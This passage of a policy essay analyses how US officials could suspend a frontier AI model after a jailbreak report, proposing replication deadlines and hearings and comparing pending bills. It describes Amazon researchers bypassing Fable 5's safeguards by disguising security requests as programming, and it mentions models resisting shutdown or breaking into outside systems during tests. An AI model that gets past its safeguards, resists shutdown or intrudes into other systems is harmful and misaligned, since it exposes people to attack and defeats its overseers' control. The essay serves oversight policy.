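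The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work under the 2018 act, although the parallel designation is unlawful. Anthropic's request for a rehearing argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

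This time officials wrote the evidence themselves, rather than getting it from a rival or investor. They were in a contract dispute with the company, so the government had an interest in the outcome and was also judging its own claims.

### Evidence from campaigners, and a listing without a review

American sanctions law gives outsiders one formal route for submitting evidence. The Global Magnitsky Act of 2016 lets the president freeze the assets of foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses or corruption. When choosing whom to sanction, he must consider credible information from other governments and from private organisations that monitor human rights. Campaign groups such as Human Rights First send files on people they want sanctioned to the State Department and the Treasury.

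Groups that send the government files in support of sanctions are not neutral, since they want the sanction and may raise money on their success. But they often have sources that officials lack, such as witnesses who would never talk to an American embassy. The government has to consider the file and make its own determination, which the Treasury must defend in court, so a bad file does not by itself freeze anyone's bank account.

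The target benefits much less from this arrangement. It may never learn who wrote the file or what was in it. The 2016 act also requires "credible evidence", but the 2017 presidential order implementing it omits those words, and in practice the Treasury applies its usual "reason to believe" standard. Groups don't have to include facts that help the accused, whereas the sworn statement for some drug petitions requires petitioners to include unfavorable information.

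Congress took the opposite approach with DJI in December 2024 and made it possible to list the company without evidence. It gave the national security agencies one year to review whether the company's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If none of them finished, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to put DJI on a list that blocks new models from the American market.

DJI repeatedly asked the agencies to start reviewing its products, but never got that review. The day before the deadline, the FCC added DJI's equipment to its Covered List along with foreign-made drones in general, after a White House group found that foreign drones as a class posed an unacceptable risk.

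Putting the burden of proof on a company can be fair if the company can produce the proof itself, as a drug maker can. DJI could offer its drones for inspection, but only a government agency could complete the review, so an agency that wanted the company listed could get that result by not doing the review. A similar law for AI models would let the government ban a model by leaving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) without enough staff to review it.

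### Secrecy and speed when a company supplies the evidence

Officials have a serious case for keeping some of this evidence secret. They could lose a source by describing how they know that a foreign service is trying to obtain a model. Publishing a jailbreak would give it to attackers. Officials may also be unable to explain why a particular software flaw worries them without revealing that the NSA knows about it.

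Little of that justifies hiding Amazon's report from Anthropic, which already knew about the finding and would have to fix the flaw. Officials could have given Anthropic the prompts and outputs while withholding whatever they knew about foreign intelligence.

A customer or host that reports a flaw may want its identity kept secret for fear of losing its contract with the developer, and officials would get fewer warnings if they always named their sources. But if the accuser sells a competing model, a developer that doesn't know who it is cannot point this out, and a judge who reads the file without the developer's input may not think to ask about it.

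The reason for speed also differs between sanctions and this export order. A sanctions target can move its money as soon as it hears about the order, so the Treasury freezes assets first and explains later. Anthropic could not have escaped an export order by learning about it a day early. The only reason to hurry was that somebody else might use the bypass in the meantime, and that risk depended on who already knew about it.

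Judges defer to officials on national security because officials know more about foreign threats. But Amazon knew more than the White House about whether a set of prompts makes Fable 5 write exploit code. If officials accepted Amazon's answer without checking it, a court that deferred to them would in effect be deferring to Amazon, which has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The NSA's check therefore matters a great deal to the legal case for the order as well as the technical one. The European Commission lost Kadi II because it had only a summary of someone else's conclusions and no evidence to support it. The administration was in a similar position on 12 June unless NSA analysts had run the prompts themselves. If they had, it could have shown a judge their results in private.

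<!-- Note to editor: the source pages did not cover Kadi II, the Treasury's "reason to believe" standard (Holy Land, Al Haramain), the Esquel case, Xiaomi, Hesai, DJI, the Global Magnitsky Act or the 2024 drone law. Those passages are written from general knowledge and need checking against sources before publication, in particular for any 2026 appeal rulings in the Hesai and DJI cases. -->

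## What review an emergency order needs

Judges in these cases asked whether officials had enough evidence to act. The amount needed depends on the harm a mistake would cause. Suspending a harmless model hurts its developer and users, while leaving a dangerous one online exposes other people to attack.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let c be the daily cost of suspending a harmless model, h the daily cost of leaving a dangerous one online, and p the chance that the model in question is dangerous. On average, leaving it online costs p × h a day and suspending it costs (1 − p) × c. Suspending is cheaper when

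p × h > (1 − p) × c, which gives p > c ÷ (c + h)

Suppose c is $10 million and h is $90 million. These invented figures put the threshold at 10%. In the earlier worked example, an interested party's report raised the chance of a serious flaw to about 11%, and a neutral replication then moved it to 68% or 1%, depending on the result.

| Evidence | Chance of danger | Average daily cost of leaving the model online | Average daily cost of suspending it |
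|---|---|---|---|
| Interested party's report | 11% | $9.5 million | $8.9 million |
| The report and a failed replication | 1% | $1.1 million | $9.9 million |
| The report and a successful replication | 68% | $61.3 million | $3.2 million |

The report alone barely supports a suspension. A failed replication ends the case for one, and a successful replication justifies extending it.

Officials who have only the report lose about $9 million a day whichever way they decide, so the speed of the test matters far more than the first decision. If they suspended the model for 18 days without testing the report, the average cost would be about $161 million. Testing the report on the first day and following the result would reduce that to about $33 million, including losses from the test's mistakes.

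The 11% could also easily fall short of the threshold. The formula assumes that suspending a dangerous model harms no one, but its honest users lose access too. Counting their loss whether or not the model is dangerous raises the threshold to c ÷ h, or 11.1%, just above the report's unrounded 10.6%. The loss from a suspension, c, can also grow as customers cancel projects or move to a rival. If c doubled after a week, even the original threshold would rise to 18%, and the report would no longer justify continuing the suspension.

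Irreversible harm lowers the threshold. Suppose a dangerous model also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of an attack that does $100 billion of lasting damage. That adds $100 million a day to h and lowers the threshold to 5%.

In the worked example, 5% of models had a serious flaw before anyone reported anything. A slightly larger disaster would therefore justify suspending every model on the market without any report. If h were more than about 80 times c, even a failed replication would not end a suspension. Officials who rely on an irreversible harm should have to explain why this particular model makes that harm more likely.

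Suspensions can also do lasting damage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue later, but he also thinks the June order permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and the reliability of its technology.

### A procedure in eight steps

The process should start with a written report, signed under penalty of perjury and sent to one designated office. CNAS proposes a single intake for jailbreak reports, run by CAISI and the NSA, so a company in Amazon's position would not have to choose which official to call. The signer would attach the prompts, the outputs, the number of attempts, any results from other models and a full statement of interests. An oath makes it riskier to leave out a test that hurt the case, which officials would otherwise struggle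 to detect, though it does not make the signer impartial. Officials could still test a model after a telephone call, but they should not base an order on the call.

The office should send the developer the same report at the same time. Officials could hold back foreign intelligence, but not the prompts and outputs, because the developer needs them to answer the report and repair the fault. A quick reply from the developer can also help the testers, for example by identifying the filter that failed.

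A tester with no stake in the accuser or the developer should then try to repeat the finding within 48 hours. This deadline is tight but realistic for a jailbreak, since the UK institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the NSA, but neither was clearly neutral in June, so at least one tester should come from outside both. Any order should exempt the testers from its restrictions. Before they begin, the testers should agree on the number of attempts and what counts as success.

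The rules have to cover what happens when a tester runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan for compulsory testing by CAISI because developers could release a model whenever the agency missed its deadline. An order that lapsed after 48 hours would have a similar weakness. But if the order stayed in force until the test was finished, officials could keep a model offline by never testing it, much as DJI ended up on a list because no agency reviewed its drones. A reasonable compromise would be to allow one 48-hour extension if the tester signs a statement of what remains to be done.

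The same tester should run the technique on other leading models, because h should include only the damage that a suspension would prevent. If attackers could still do two-thirds of the damage by switching to Kimi K2.7, h falls from $90 million to $30 million and the threshold rises to 25%. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". If every model has a dangerous weakness, officials have a reason to act on all of them or to protect the likely targets, but little reason to suspend just one.

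Officials should also choose the narrowest measure that would work. CNAS lists several, ranging from patching the jailbreak, to broader safeguard repairs and user identity checks, to ending public access. Suppose blocking only security-related requests costs $2 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm. That block is worth ordering once the chance of danger exceeds about 3%. A full suspension costs another $8 million and prevents the remaining $18 million of harm, so the extra step is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 8 ÷ (8 + 18), or 31%. On these figures, the 11% chance of danger after an unreplicated report justifies the partial block, but officials should wait for the replication before ordering a full shutdown. If no partial measure would work, 11% is just enough to justify a full pause while the tester finishes.

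An emergency order needs written reasons from the day it takes effect. They should identify the model's behaviour, the tests, the legal standard, the harm officials expect and the conditions for lifting the order. If officials write their reasons later, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, they can fit them to anything learned since the order took effect.

If an emergency order has an expiry date, officials must review it before they can extend it. The first order could last until the replication deadline, and a successful replication could extend it for 14 days. Each renewal would need fresh evidence, because the developer may have repaired the fault or a rival may have released a stronger model. Without an expiry date, the developer would have to persuade the officials who issued the order to lift it.

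The last step is a hearing, within those 14 days, before someone who did not issue the order. That person could be a judge with security clearance, advised by a technical expert whom neither side chose. The government should have to prove that its test results are more likely true than not, which is the ordinary standard in civil cases.

The judge should ask whether the proven results put the risk above the threshold. The government should not have to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not, because a 50% standard treats acting against a safe model and failing to act against a dangerous one as equally bad, and here the second mistake is nine times as bad as the first.

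### When harm is already under way

If someone is already using a jailbreak to attack people, officials should not wait for most of these steps. But they would need some sign of actual use, such as a victim, a developer's logs or an intelligence report. Finding a jailbreak circulating online comes close to such a sign, but merely knowing that one exists does not, since every leading model has some.

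| Step | No sign of an attack | Attack under way |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn report | Before any order | A short signed statement first, the rest within a day |
| Copy to the developer | As soon as the office receives it | With the order |
| Replication | Before a full suspension, within 48 hours | Within 48 hours after the order |
| Comparison with other models | With the replication | With the replication |
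| Narrowest measure | Before the order | Officials may start wide, then narrow the order |
| Written reasons | With the order | A paragraph with the order, the rest within 48 hours |
| Expiry | 14 days | 48 hours unless the replication succeeds |
| Hearing | Within 14 days of the order | The same |

An official's evidence can replace an outsider's report if the government saw the attack first. The official should sign it on the same terms as the outsider would.

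### Running June through the procedure

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have had Amazon's report on the night of Thursday 11 June, and the testers would have had until Saturday night.

Officials would first have had to say whether anyone was using the technique. No attack has come to light, but Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access. If officials had solid intelligence that this group was using Amazon's jailbreak, the shutdown they ordered on Friday would have been proper. They would then have had to show that intelligence to a judge.

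Without an attack, the decision would have depended on the tests. The replication would probably have succeeded, since both sides accept that the researchers got past some safeguards. The comparison with other models would therefore have mattered most.

If Anthropic was right that even its small models could do the same work, the suspension would have prevented almost no harm. Officials could have asked for a repair and left Fable 5 online. But if the bypass let users reach abilities that only Mythos 5 had, a full suspension of the public model would have been justified until Anthropic had a working filter. The filter resulted from about two weeks of talks, so Fable 5 might still have been offline for nearly as long as it was.

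A partial block would have been harder to design here than in the worked example. Anthropic might have sent security-related requests to an older model, as its new filter does. But Amazon's researchers had disguised security work as ordinary programming, so a crude filter might have missed it or blocked much ordinary programming too.

An order against Mythos 5 would have needed separate evidence, since Amazon's finding concerned the public version's safeguards. If officials feared that a partner had links to China, they could have cut off that partner's access.

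### What the bills would require

Three of the four House members who questioned Lutnick in June have since backed bills. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists Scott Franklin as a sponsor. Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Anthropic circulated a third text in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October.

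| Proposal | When the government may act | Who supplies technical evidence | Who reviews the decision first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | On a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed evaluators; none required for a first order | A hearing officer whom the Secretary of Commerce may choose |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a "covered incident" | Homeland Security makes the finding | The same Secretary, then an appeals court |
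| Anthropic's draft, October | When a court finds a foreseeable and imminent risk | Evaluators that certify themselves, and Commerce | A federal court, before any order |

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the closest of the three to the procedure above. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary of Commerce must give the developer notice and a chance to repair the fault or, if the danger is too imminent for that, explain why in writing. The order must describe the danger, any repair that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. At a hearing, the developer gets all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, though the bill does not define "adequate".

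It is much weaker on testing. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment. A final order requires one only if the Secretary has published methods for conducting the assessment, so the Secretary can avoid testing by not publishing any. The White House already keeps its framework for evaluating models unpublished.

The timetable is slow too. A provisional order can last 45 days, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide after a developer asks for a hearing. During that time, courts can review the order only on constitutional claims. The June controls lasted 18 days, so they could have ended before anyone outside Commerce ruled on them. If suspending a harmless model costs $10 million a day, 45 days cost $450 million. To justify risking that loss to prevent an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, officials would need to think the attack about 31% likely.

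The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". This definition requires the risk to be imminent, but not the harm. A Secretary could argue that any very capable model presents such a risk today, even if an attack is years away.

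The definition also leaves Anthropic's main defence from June in doubt. It covers help with a cyber weapon that is "not publicly available", which seems to exclude help that anyone can get from Kimi K2.7, and a developer could cite that clause. But the Secretary could cite the separate exception for public information, which applies only if people can find the information somewhere other than in a foundation model, the bill's term for systems like these.

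The bill's evaluators would have better incentives than today's. Commerce would license them, they would have to show independence from the AI industry, and they could lose their licence if models they had verified proved unsafe. They would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But each of the largest developers would still hire its own evaluator, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. Commerce could order an extra assessment after a report like Amazon's, but the bill doesn't set a deadline in hours for completing it.

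The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these emergency orders as the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That restriction might not have stopped Lutnick, whose letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the bill did not apply.

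Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That would place the first burden on the developer, as drug law does, and give officials a normal process against which to compare an emergency order. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could probably repeat a jailbreak within hours. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

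The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not have allowed the June order. The Secretary of Homeland Security could act only after a "covered incident", such as a model resisting shutdown, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. These thresholds are much lower than those in the FRONTIER Act, but the harm must already have happened. The bill also excludes anything that occurs during red-teaming or other structured testing, which produced Amazon's finding.

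An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, objects that this exclusion leaves out the incidents that worried Congress, in which models under test broke into other companies' systems. Developers need room to test without triggering a shutdown order, so a better rule would exempt faults that stay inside the test and cover those that reach real computers or remain in the product on sale.

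The bill requires officials to act in proportion to the incident, which is a version of the narrowest-measure rule, but its review process is poor. A developer has 48 hours to petition the Secretary who issued the order, and the petition fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The developer can then go to an appeals court. The order has no expiry date.

### Anthropic's bill and its interest in the threshold

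Anthropic's draft bill sets the hardest test for the government to meet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

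According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public (c in the formula). Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model online (h). Proving the risk would still bring some of h into the case.

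Anthropic would have benefited from this test in June. Based on public information, Amazon's report would probably have failed it, and Anthropic would have kept its main product online. When the draft leaked, the company was about five weeks from selling shares to the public, and investors would pay more for a company that officials could not shut down in an afternoon. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic trying to protect itself from a "capricious" administration.

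That interest is a reason to read the draft closely, but it does not show that Anthropic is wrong. The $1 billion and 50-person figures come from California law and also appear in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's distinctive demand is that a court decide first, and it is not absurd for anyone to want that after June.

Just before the June order, Amodei called for third-party testing on looser terms than those in the October draft. As Axios summarised his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release when the tests showed unacceptable risks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's framework covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The October draft requires Commerce to make its own detailed case even when an evaluator has already warned of a risk. Anthropic thus asked for a stronger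 check on the government after the government had acted against it.

The draft's rules for evaluators are weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and a developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

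Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, has answered some of the criticism. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he compared the draft to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards and said the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft would leave export controls in place. This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the draft would prohibit every other agency and official from suspending a model. Both could be true if an order like the one in June, which formally barred only foreigners, does not count as a suspension.

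Going to court first need not be slow. Mowshowitz notes that under the workplace safety law Cimino mentioned, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. A sensible rule would require officials to go to a judge first when there is no sign of an attack, and let them act alone for 48 hours when there is one. The parts of Anthropic's draft that its critics quote don't make this distinction.

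### Speed, secrecy and capture

Some officials will think even 48 hours is too long. An attacker with a working jailbreak can do permanent damage in an afternoon, and it may go unnoticed until later. For that reason, Loveless, an export lawyer, calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move" in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*.

The procedure already allows an immediate order when there are signs of an attack, and a partial block or short pause when there are none. The government can also do much of the comparison in advance. Helen Toner suggested to Axios that someone assess the most capable models inside each company every quarter, instead of rushing tests before each launch. An agency with those results could check rival models' capabilities as soon as a report arrives. Some attacks will still happen before anyone sees signs of them, and a government that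 finds this unacceptable should lower the threshold openly.

Sharing the report also gives more people a chance to leak it, and running the prompts on a rival's hosted model reveals them to that rival. But the developer needs the prompts to repair its model, and so does any rival with the same weakness. Testers can run open models like Kimi K2.7 on their own computers and ask other companies to switch off logging for the test. The published reasons can describe the type of request and the success rate without printing the prompts. Delaying publication by a few weeks would do little harm as long as the developer and the judge have the full report.

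Capture of the testers is harder to prevent. The few people who can test these models well have often worked for the developers or hope to, and a government tester answers to officials who may already have taken a side. Assigning testers at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second tester re-check their work would help, as it did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

The FRONTIER Act would add a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office on how independent the evaluators are. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones. Government testers would need a properly staffed office, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, casts doubt on whether the bill provides one.

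A captured tester can also do less damage when someone else holds the hearing. Even a judge who doesn't know whether a jailbreak is serious can see that the tester skipped the rival models or changed the pass mark partway through.

### Protecting those who report

A company may stay silent rather than sign a sworn statement about a business partner. A cloud host could lose a contract, a customer could lose access to the model, and an outside tester could face a lawsuit for breaking the developer's terms of use. Officials would then hear about fewer real flaws.

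An oath would deter some reports that officials are better off without. In the worked example, the interested party reported 90% of the flawed models and 40% of the sound ones. If an oath cut those rates to 80% and 20%, officials would miss ten more flawed models out of 100 but would handle 380 fewer false reports, and the chance that a report was right would rise from 11% to 17%. If the oath mainly silenced honest reporters, it would do more harm than good, so the rules have to protect people who report in good faith.

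Employees need protection most, because they may know about a flaw long before any outsider does, but the July FRONTIER Act gives them none. The bill replaced a discussion draft described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July bill, says the earlier draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry, with rights they could not sign away. Under the July bill, employees could use the confidential channel for incidents, which accepts reports from any "member of the public", but they would have no protection against being fired for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says whistleblowers have no avenue for reporting violations.

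Companies could have a duty to report as well as a right. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce within seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. As described there, the duty does not cover cloud hosts, so it would not have applied to Amazon's finding about Fable 5. Extending the duty to hosts would help, because a host can more easily explain a report to its business partner if the law required it.

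The law should also bar developers from firing an employee, cutting off a customer, ending a contract or suing a tester because of an honest report. It should penalize anyone who knowingly hides a contrary result, but not people who make honest mistakes. Someone too afraid to sign a report could still send an anonymous tip, which would be enough to justify a test but not an order.

The office could also keep a reporter's name secret at first and tell the developer only what kind of interest the reporter has, such as a competing product or a hosting contract. If an independent tester then reproduces the finding, the government can rely on the tester's results, and the reporter's name matters much less. If officials want to act on the original report alone, the developer should learn who wrote it.

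<!-- Note to editor: the source pages did not include the texts of the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act or the revised FRONTIER Act. Those passages rest on a short summary of Transformer's December 2026 article, and the comparison of the FRONTIER Act is based on its July 2026 text. The account of Anthropic's October draft comes from press reports and quotations, not the full draft. Please check all four against the texts before publication. -->
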